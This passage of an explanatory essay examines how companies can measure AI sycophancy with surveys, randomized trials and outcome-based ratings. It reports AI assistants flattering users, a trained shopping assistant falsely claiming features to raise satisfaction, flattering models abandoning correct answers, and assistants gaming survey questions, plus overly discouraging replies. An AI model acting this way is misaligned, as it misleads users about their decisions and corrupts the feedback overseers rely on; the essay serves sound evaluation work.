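Conversation logs can add evidence that doesn't depend on users' opinions. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 95,000 messages from 1,015 people in the trial. It counted requests that treat the AI as an authority on personal questions, such as asking it to decide whether to leave a partner instead of asking what to consider. People with the sycophantic assistant made more of these requests. This fits their weaker preference for advice from friends and family, but it doesn't show that they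 made worse decisions.

### Whether participants knew they were being validated

At the end of the three weeks, participants rated how much their assistant had validated them, openly or implicitly, and how much it had challenged them. Ibrahim and colleagues subtracted the challenge rating from the validation rating. They report that participants' descriptions matched each assistant's intended behavior.

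In studies of single conversations, people judged flattering and critical models equally objective when they discussed personal conflicts, and they saw chatbots that validated their political views as unbiased. These findings need not contradict the trial's, because people in those studies judged the assistant, while people in the trial mostly reported what it had done. A person can know that an assistant agreed with everything they said and still consider it objective, because they think they were right.

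Repeated use probably doesn't explain the difference. The 391 people in the second study had only one conversation, and those with the sycophantic assistant already reported much more validation. So users seem able to report validation early, but they don't hold it against the assistant, since the same groups also rated it as more helpful.

This is encouraging for descriptive questions, with some reservations. The check compared group averages, and each participant knew only one of the assistants. A user who rates validation at 6 out of 7 can't tell whether that is unusual, and neither can a company with no comparison group. The ratings also don't show whether participants thought they deserved the validation. This assistant also had instructions to support the user's views, so people might find it harder to describe an assistant that flatters only now and then.

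In the fifth study, 500 people each had a short conversation with all three assistants, unlabeled and in random order, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent expected by chance, so people still favored flattery when they had just seen the alternatives.

People's reasons for choosing an assistant were more informative than their choices. Those who picked the sycophantic assistant were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging one more often cited objective advice. A company that runs side-by-side tests could ask for a reason each time and be wary of a version that people prefer for its understanding and ease but not for its usefulness. But these conversations lasted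 only three turns each, so people were judging first impressions.

### When the appeal wears off

Other trials have tested features besides flattery that please users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a chatbot's internal activity to vary, in small steps, how hard it tried to befriend people. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. Friendliness differs from flattery, since a friendly chatbot can disagree, but it also wins approval quickly.

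In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. At the first session, the friendlier versions scored 11 points higher than the colder ones on how engaging they were. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the friendlier versions fell by about 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the colder ones rose by about 0.19.

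At that rate, the lead would still have been more than 9 points after a week. A company that ran a one-week test, as Meta's team typically did with its chat characters, would have seen most of the novelty effect and little of the decline. The helpfulness ratings were less misleading because they hardly differed between the friendlier and colder versions throughout the month.

Repeating a session rating can correct for novelty, but it didn't correct for flattery in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, where the sycophantic assistant kept its lead for three weeks. People may tire of a chatbot's jokes sooner than of being told they are right, but this is only a guess because the two trials used different models and questions.

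Kirk and colleagues also found that people could become more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less. Users of the friendlier versions scored 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended and about 6 points higher on desire for future AI companionship. Sadness at parting rose over the month, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. The researchers classified 23 percent of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less. A company that asked users how much they would miss its assistant might mistake this attachment for satisfaction.

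The researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot so that the study would not rely entirely on self-reports. Forty-four percent did, and the odds were about twice as high as among 1,506 other people who had talked to a chatbot only once. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long trial or the single conversation, so this comparison is weaker than the comparisons between versions.

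People enjoyed the friendlier versions more, and these versions improved their mood after conversations by about 2.5 points on average, but this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, the friendlier versions had made no discernible difference to emotional or social health, for better or worse. Better immediate ratings therefore did not correspond to better well-being later.

### What a comparison group can rule out

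Sometimes a delayed survey mainly shows that a seemingly good result has nothing to do with the assistant's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. About 95 percent returned two to three weeks later.

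Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 percent reported following the advice. In the follow-up, the researchers asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, and their well-being had also improved more.

The hobby group showed the same pattern, with about the same one-point difference. The advice on serious problems had no advantage over tips about hobbies and made no difference to well-being at the follow-up. People who act on advice may already be more motivated to change their lives, or they may give the answers they think researchers want.

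Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Talking about a failing relationship is less pleasant than talking about gardening, even if it does no lasting damage, so a mood question at the end of a session can also make a conversation look worse than it was. A candid assistant could therefore score lower for raising a painful subject.

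In an exploratory analysis of this trial, Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them more, although their overall measure of sycophancy showed no such link. The trial didn't vary flattery, and users influence what a chatbot says, so people inclined to follow advice may have prompted more flattery.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial in which OpenAI and MIT researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. All participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, so there was no group without a chatbot. They answered questions about their mood daily and their emotional state weekly, and completed longer questionnaires at the start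 and end.

On average, people finished the month slightly less lonely but socializing less. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, the full account of the trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that holidays or the change of season could explain both changes, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. The random assignment supports comparisons between voice and text, but not between using ChatGPT and not using it.

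The trial also can't show how emotional dependence and problematic use changed during the first week. The researchers first measured both at the end of that week, since most people can't report dependence on a chatbot they haven't used yet, so any earlier change became part of the baseline. Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 981 finished, so those who stayed may not be typical.

Comparison groups can also prevent a company from giving a new feature too much credit. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice every day for five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile drawn from a survey, and a third's had neither. People's views of how competent and useful the chatbot was, and how close they felt to it, changed over time, but more because of repeated use than personalization. If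 a company added memory to its assistant and surveyed users before and after, it could easily mistake growing familiarity for a benefit of memory.

### Rating the advice once the outcome is known

The other approach is to wait for an outcome and then ask for a rating. When people rate advice immediately, they have to predict how well it will work, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this a judgment based on foresight, as opposed to one based on hindsight. In simplified form:

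value in foresight = sum of (probability the user expects × value of each outcome)

value in hindsight = sum of (actual probability × value of each outcome)

Suppose a successful cafe is worth +1 to its owner and a failed one −1, and the real chance of success is 50 percent. If a candid assistant tells the owner this, the cafe's expected value in foresight and its average value in hindsight are both 0. If a flattering assistant persuades the owner that the chance is 90 percent, the value in foresight rises to 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, while the average value in hindsight stays at 0. An assistant trained on immediate ratings can therefore earn a higher score by raising expectations without improving outcomes.

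Liang and colleagues tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. A customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the assistant to find out which of three products had it. The researchers scored each purchase like this:

| What the customer did | Score |
|---|---|
| Bought a product without the required feature | −1 |
| Bought nothing | 0 |
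| Bought a suitable product | Lowest price of any suitable product / price paid |

A customer who paid $1,000 when a suitable television was available for $800 would score 0.8. The researchers trained small language models as assistants, while a larger model played the customers and gave the ratings.

When the simulated customers gave feedback right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training, but the average score fell below zero, which means that by this measure they would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. When the customers learned something about the outcome before giving feedback, satisfaction and the average score rose together. In an online study, real people also made better purchases and were more satisfied with the assistants trained on this delayed feedback than with those trained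 on immediate feedback.

The outcomes were simulated, so developers could use the method without waiting for anyone to buy a television. It works because the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. But a customer who buys a television can quickly check its resolution, and there is no similar specification to check when an assistant flatters someone about a quarrel.

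A small experiment shows that confidence and later satisfaction can rank two assistants differently. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, had 21 people manage a pretend portfolio of investment funds. Each person used two assistants, in random order. One recommended trades, and the other asked people to write down their own reasoning, then commented on what they might have missed. After trading, participants saw how the portfolio had performed over the next two simulated years.

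| Share of participants | Assistant that recommended trades | Assistant that commented on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in the decision, before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied with the decision, after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |

A company that asked only about confidence would have picked the assistant that recommended trades. But the gap between 86 and 67 percent is the difference between 18 and 14 people out of 21, so a few different answers would have closed it. Confidence and satisfaction are also different things, so people might have answered the two questions differently even before they saw the result. Reicherts and colleagues present the figures as exploratory and ran no significance tests.

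### Looking back over a month

Many conversations have no single outcome, but users can still judge a longer period of use. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) proposed collecting such judgments for recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see. They argued that people judge better when they have information and time to think. Many people, for example, watch more television than they later endorse. A recommender could show users a summary of their past month, ask them to reflect on it, and then ask how happy they were with it or how well it matched their goals. Some technology companies had tried versions of this idea, sometimes called "the regret test".

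Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues built a tool that analyzed people's chat histories with AI assistants, and 52 people donated about 140,000 messages. Before seeing the tool's report, participants underestimated how often they asked AI for personal judgments and decisions. Afterward, many expressed surprise and dissatisfaction, and said they intended to rely on AI less for such things.

The summary gave them information they couldn't easily have remembered, which makes it more promising than asking people to look back. A similar report on flattery might show a user that the assistant had sided with them in 58 of their last 60 disagreements with other people. Users could see the pattern in the total without having to recognize flattery in any one reply.

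The 52 people who volunteered their chat histories were probably more interested in their AI use than most people are. Telling people how often they have treated a chatbot as an oracle may also suggest to them that they should worry. Since resolving to change is much easier than changing, a company could test the effect on behavior by showing a random half of users a neutral summary instead of the analysis, then comparing how the two groups use the assistant a month later.

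### What hindsight gets wrong

People tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the result was mostly luck. In the investment study, the researchers made up the future prices, so participants' satisfaction depended partly on whether their funds happened to rise. Similarly, a cafe owner might blame good advice for a failure caused by roadworks, or thank a flatterer for success that came from a new office opening next door.

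A randomly assigned comparison group helps, because luck should affect both groups about equally. Suppose 30 percent of people who plan a cafe with a flattering assistant see the business fail, compared with 20 percent of those who use a candid one. That difference is a d of about 0.23, which a company could probably detect with about 300 people in each group. The company would then know that the flattering assistant led to more failures, even though no individual could say whether it caused theirs.

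Good advice can also leave a user with no outcome to rate:

| Plan | After flattering advice | After candid advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The user opens the cafe, probably succeeds and thanks the assistant | The user opens the cafe, probably succeeds and may remember the criticism as needless |
| Weak | The user opens the cafe, probably fails and may blame the assistant | The user may not open the cafe, and never learns what they avoided |

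The simulated shopping study solved this by scoring a customer who bought nothing above one who bought the wrong thing. Real users can't make that comparison, so the person who gains most from candid advice may remember it only as discouraging. A company should survey everyone it assigned to each assistant, including those who never opened a cafe. The advice affected who opened one, so surveying only cafe owners would make the two groups no longer comparable.

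Users may also misremember a conversation once they know how their plan turned out. The owner of a failed cafe, for example, may recall having had doubts all along, or remember the assistant as more enthusiastic than it was. A safer method is to ask users on the day of the conversation how likely their plan is to succeed, save the answer, and later ask only what happened. Neither question requires them to remember the conversation or have an opinion of the assistant. If users of one assistant gave their plans a 90 percent chance of success and half of the plans succeeded, the users were overconfident by 40 percentage points.

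The hardest cases are those in which users never find out that the flattery misled them. In Anthropic's analysis of thumbs ratings, people who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average approval. More time wouldn't necessarily help them find out, especially if they asked the same assistant to explain what had happened. An assistant that had praised the cafe plan could later tell the owner that the town wasn't ready for the idea. The hindsight method assumes that the assistant can't influence what users learn about the outcome, which may not be true in everyday life.

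Someone who ends a friendship after an assistant agrees that the friend is selfish may never hear the friend's side. A year later, they could sincerely report that the advice was good. The company could also ask how satisfied they are with their social life. If many such users reported less satisfaction than a comparison group, the company would have evidence of a problem that none of them had noticed.

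## Testing a survey on a deliberately flattering model and acting on the result

A company can test whether its survey detects flattery by trying it on an assistant deliberately made more flattering. It recruits users who agree to take part, randomly assigns each to the normal or the flattering version, and asks everyone the same questions. If users of the flattering version report more enjoyment but less disagreement, flattery raises scores on the enjoyment question, and the disagreement question can help detect it. If enough people answer a question and both groups answer it alike, that question neither favors flattery nor helps detect it.

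The experiments on quarrels and political opinions had a similar design, but researchers ran them to learn what flattery does to people. A company testing its own survey should use the wording, timing and screen it plans to use for real launches, because a question that works in a paid 20-minute study might not work in a pop-up.

### Making the assistant flatter, and checking that it does

The easiest way to make a model flattering is to change its system prompt. Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to treat users' actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) prompted GPT-5.4-mini to flatter users at two strengths. The mild version acknowledged the user's view before raising any concern, and criticized only gently. The strong version avoided challenging the user's assumptions and moved toward the user's view when the user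 pushed back. They also tested the model with no special instructions and with an "objective" prompt that put accuracy above agreement.

A mildly flattering version of the model is worth including because real flattery may be subtle. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt only that the April 2025 update was slightly off, so a survey that detects only obvious flattery could miss a similar update.

Ideally, the versions differ only in how much they flatter. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their assistants the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. Naveed and Fain used prompts that changed the tone as well as the amount of agreement, so they can't tell which of the two their participants reacted to. They did check that flattery hadn't made the model less knowledgeable. On general-knowledge questions that didn't mention a user's opinion, all four versions got 53 or 54 percent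 right.

The company can't rely on participants' impressions to confirm that the flattering version flatters, because it is testing whether those impressions are accurate. It needs independent graders to read samples of the conversations without knowing which version produced them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested their assistants on benchmarks before the study, then used language models to grade the conversations.

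Model graders need specific questions. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a system in which Claude answers fixed questions about each conversation, such as "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?" It warns that if researchers ask for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small, so they should offer an option such as "nothing notable". People should also grade some of the conversations so that the company knows how often the model graders are wrong.

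Relying on a single measure is also risky. Naveed and Fain found that the mild and strong versions both validated users in 94 percent of replies. The difference between them was much clearer when they described the same conflict twice, once from each person's side, and counted how often the model told both people they weren't at fault. A company could do this with a dispute over a cafe's lease, asking once as the tenant and once as the landlord.

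### Protecting the people who take part

A planted-flattery test deliberately exposes people to a flattering assistant, which an ordinary A/B test can do by accident, as OpenAI's did. Participants therefore have to give informed consent, and an outside ethics board should review the plan. But telling participants to watch for flattery will make the survey seem more sensitive than it is. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that some will get an altered assistant whose advice may be worse than usual, without saying who. Afterward, the company should tell each person which version they had and how it behaved.

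The topic matters too. Naveed and Fain had people discuss policies such as a four-day workweek, or get feedback on an email about a wrong order or noisy neighbors. In the policy discussions, their software blocked all other subjects. Participants could withdraw at any time, and the researchers told them not to share identifying details. Ibrahim and colleagues also obtained consent and ethics approval, but they chose dilemmas in which uncritical support could do real harm. Such topics are riskier for participants but more likely to reveal an effect on people's lives.

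A company could reduce the risk by using a fictional decision. It could give every participant the same plan for a cafe whose sales won't cover the rent, have them discuss it with the model, and then ask whether they would sign the lease. Nobody would lose money, and the company would know the right answer. However, people may care less about an invented cafe than about their own, and this design can't show whether flattery affects friendships.

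### How many people to ask

The number of answers needed from each group depends on the effect size, d:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages. Rounding 15.7 up gives the 16/d² rule.

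| Difference to detect | Found by | d | Answers per group | Invitations per group if 6% answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esteem support, after one conversation | Ibrahim and colleagues | 0.73 | 30 | 500 |
| Quality of responses, after one conversation | Cheng and colleagues | 0.33 | 145 | 2,400 |
| Satisfaction with social contact, over three weeks | Ibrahim and colleagues | 0.20 | 390 | 6,500 |
| An effect half that size | Hypothetical | 0.10 | 1,570 | 26,000 |

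Researchers can easily overestimate their ability to detect small effects. Cheng and colleagues recruited 800 people for their live experiment to detect effects as small as 0.1. By this formula, 400 people in each of two groups are enough to detect only an effect of about 0.2 or larger.

The order in which the company recruits users and assigns them to a version also matters. If it assigns 6,500 users to each version and then sends them a survey, the 6 percent who answer may be different kinds of people in the two groups, because flattery can affect who answers. If it instead sends all 13,000 invitations first and randomly divides the 780 or so people who accept, the two groups start out alike, and it needs no more invitations. The volunteers may not be typical users, but the comparison between the two groups is fair.

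Some volunteers will still drop out. At the 16 percent rate in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the company would need to start with about 470 people per group to finish with 390. Testing more questions also requires more people. With ten questions, a common precaution against false alarms is to lower the significance threshold from 5 to 0.5 percent, which raises the number who must finish from 390 to about 670 per group. The company could keep that number lower by deciding in advance which two or three questions matter most.

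### Satisfaction scores that missed the flattery

Naveed and Fain ran a study close to the test described here. They randomly assigned 200 people to one of the four versions for three policy discussions, and another 198 to one of the four for the email tasks. The table compares the versions' behavior on benchmarks with people's satisfaction after the discussions, rated on a five-point scale.

| Version | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Told both sides of a conflict they weren't at fault | Satisfaction, compared with the objective version |
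|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 19% | – |
| Normal | 60% | 25% | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 45% | 41% | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 9% | 63% | +0.52 |

Ratings of satisfaction, respect and trust didn't differ significantly between the normal assistant and either flattering version. The strongly flattering version abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure, yet people were about as satisfied with it as with the normal assistant. They may not have seen this fault, because their discussions were about opinions and the researchers measured accuracy on separate factual questions.

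The study was also fairly small, with about 50 people per version. At that size, a simple comparison can reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 or more, well above the 0.33 that Cheng and colleagues found for quality. Another likely reason is that the normal assistant was already quite flattering. On one set of questions with two possible answers, it matched the user's stated view 72 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the objective version and 90 percent for the strongly flattering one. A neutral model would match about half the time.

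A company that compares its normal assistant only with a more flattering one could therefore find no difference and wrongly blame the survey. Adding a less flattering version makes the test more informative. In this study, it showed that satisfaction did vary with the assistant's behavior, but in the wrong direction, because people were least satisfied with the version that best resisted pressure.

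In the email tasks, an AI grader scored people's drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which version of the assistant they had used. Scores rose by about 0.3 points on average from first to final draft, and final quality did not detectably differ between versions. The emails were short and simple, so a more candid assistant may have had little to improve.

It would also make sense to test the survey on an assistant that criticizes too much. An assistant that objects to everything would score high on "It challenged me", and a company that relied on that item could end up with a tiresome product. This is a real risk. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's testing and safety, Anthropic says that sycophancy had fallen markedly since Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, had become slightly more common.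 A question such as "Did it raise a problem that you later found was real?" might distinguish useful criticism from needless criticism.

### Deciding what to do with a new model

Once a company knows which questions respond to flattery, it can use them to judge a new model. The table below is an illustration, not an established standard. It assumes the company randomly assigned users to the current or new model, asked for ratings after sessions, and checked a month later how users' plans or work had turned out.

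| Result for the new model | What it supports | What else could explain it | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings up, outcomes up | The model is better, and users can tell | More confident users may describe the same results more favorably | Release it if measured results, such as sales or corrected errors, agree |
| Ratings up, "it challenged me" down, outcomes flat | The model flatters more | It may have stopped making pointless objections, or harm may take longer to appear | Hold the release and have graders check whether it still objects to plans with known flaws |
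| Ratings down, outcomes up | The model is more candid and more useful | It may be slower or ruder for unrelated reasons, or users with bad outcomes may not have answered | Follow up with people who stopped answering, and try gentler wording before giving up the gains |
| Ratings down, "it challenged me" up, outcomes flat | The model criticizes needlessly | Users may have avoided bad plans, which leaves no visible result | Check how many users dropped a plan, and whether they had good reason to |

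A difference that isn't statistically significant is not enough to call a result "flat". If 390 people answer in each group and the averages are identical, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.14 standard deviations. With 50 people in each group, the range is −0.39 to 0.39, which includes an effect twice the size of the one on social satisfaction, so a small study can easily make the second pattern look harmless.

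The third pattern would probably be the hardest for a company to act on. The company would see lower ratings within days, and some users might switch to a more flattering competitor, while the benefit would show up in users' lives a month later. A company is more likely to accept lower ratings and the risk of losing users if it has written down its rules before seeing any results. Ibrahim and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance for a similar reason, since people who already know the results can usually find a reason to prefer the convenient ones.

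### Training an assistant on survey answers

Companies can also use surveys in training. They can train a model to predict how users would answer a survey question, then reward the assistant for replies that raise the predicted rating. The risk is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose correcting a faulty sales forecast in a cafe's business plan raises users' average rating by 0.2 points, while praising the plan raises it by 0.3. Training on the rating will encourage both, but will encourage praise more.

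Questions that detect flattery can also lose their value if a company trains its assistant on the answers. An assistant rewarded when users say yes to "Did the assistant disagree with anything you said?" could learn to object to a minor detail and praise everything else, and users would truthfully say yes. Asking whether a user's plan succeeded is harder to game, but an assistant rewarded for successful plans could learn to steer people toward unambitious ones.

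Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has trained a recommender system on questionnaire answers (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). The app shows viewers the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" They can answer "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain" only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. The question appears on about 0.5 percent of video views, and viewers answer it less than 2 percent of the time, which gives at most about one answer per 10,000 views.

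With so few answers, the main difficulty was to keep data on clicks and watch time from drowning them out. Li and colleagues added a separate part to the ranking model that learns only from the questionnaire. It looks at pairs of videos and learns to score the one with the better answer higher, much as a reward model learns from side-by-side choices. The full system then tries to reduce a combined error:

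total error = error on behavior + λ₁ × error on questionnaire answers + λ₂ × disagreement between the main ranking and the questionnaire

The last term pushes the main ranking toward the order the questionnaire answers support. The two λ values set how much the questionnaire counts.

In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 percent, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 percent. Watch time rose by about half a percent. The gains were small but consistent, and the questionnaire at least didn't conflict with the company's other goals.

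It is less clear that viewers were better off. Li and colleagues trained the system on the same question they used to judge it, so satisfaction could have risen only because the system got better at pleasing people in the moment. More watch time doesn't show that viewers benefited, because people often watch more than they later endorse. The researchers also checked the questionnaire by showing that its answers agreed with viewers' behavior, although they used a questionnaire because behavior is a noisy and biased guide to satisfaction. A question kept out of training, such as whether people were glad the next day that they had watched, would have been a stronger test.

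There is still a good case for training on survey answers. A company that doesn't has to train on something else, such as thumbs ratings or watch time, which may be worse. The simulated shopping study by Liang and colleagues suggests that answers people give after seeing an outcome are particularly promising. It would also be a waste to ask users carefully what helped them and never use their answers directly to improve the assistant.

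But a company that trains on every question has no independent way to tell whether a higher score means a better assistant. It should probably train on some questions and reserve others, including at least one descriptive question and one outcome question. It should ask different users the reserved questions and avoid comparing dozens of candidate models on them, because repeatedly picking the top scorer is a slower way of training on them. It should also repeat the planted-flattery test after training to see whether the reserved questions still work.

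Users may want to know whether their answers could be used for training. Anthropic rules out training on Claude Code's session ratings, but its terms for other feedback are broader. It says it will use answers from interviews its AI interviewer conducted in December 2025 to "improve our models and services", and that it may use answers from interviews completed after March 23, 2026 for "research and improvements". Neither phrase makes clear whether this includes training.

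Companies can also train against flattery without using survey answers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25 percent of those about relationships. Claude was more likely to flatter people who pushed back. Anthropic built artificial relationship scenarios based on the ways people push back and had Claude write two responses to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded the responses against the company's written principles for how Claude should behave.

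To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, all shared by users through the thumbs buttons, and had newer models continue them as if they had written the earlier replies. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things had also changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. Using thumbs ratings only to find difficult cases seems better than treating them as a reward. It also leaves survey answers available as an outside check, which is useful when Claude grades both the training responses and the conversations.

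### What companies have done since April 2025

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.

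This promise addresses OpenAI's mistake in April. But it doesn't specify how strong testers' doubts must be, and outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has kept it unless the company describes a launch it delayed or canceled. The volunteers may also be unusually keen users, and OpenAI didn't promise to ask them about anything beyond their impressions.

In its August 2025 statement on long-term usefulness, OpenAI said that "less time in the product" is often a sign that ChatGPT worked, though it still tracks how often people return. Nick Turley, who leads ChatGPT, later said on the technology podcast BG2Pod that he cares "a lot about long term retention". Retention over many months is probably a better sign than a thumbs-up, because people may eventually abandon an assistant that gives them bad advice. But it is a poor test for flattery, because trial users of HH, the flattering candidate,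 came back more often.

OpenAI has since developed a way to estimate how often a model will misbehave before anyone uses it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Model graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of problem, including encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions, but sycophancy had no category of its own.

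The method usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly, but it missed a large increase in emotional reliance. It forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which may be fixable. Even an accurate simulation can't replace a survey, because no user reads the replies it generates.

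OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about the safety of the launch, covering cybersecurity, resistance to manipulation, alignment and behavior monitoring, among other things. None of them mentions sycophancy or user surveys. OpenAI did require Astra to pass alignment tests before employees could use it widely, so the company now blocks at least some uses of a model because of how the model behaves. It also tested how Astra handles emotional reliance in users under 18, and found an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. The seven points are an overview and leave things out, and OpenAI may run surveys that it never publishes.

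Both companies have published large studies of users' experiences, but presented them as research. OpenAI said that its work with MIT on emotional use of ChatGPT could help guide how such platforms are developed, and Anthropic presented its interviews with about 81,000 people as a study of what they want from AI. It isn't clear whether either company has ever held back a model because of users' survey answers.

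Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show what people did with Claude's guidance, and suggests using its AI interviewer to follow up with them. If Anthropic first randomly assigned those people to two versions of Claude, it could also learn which version gave better advice.
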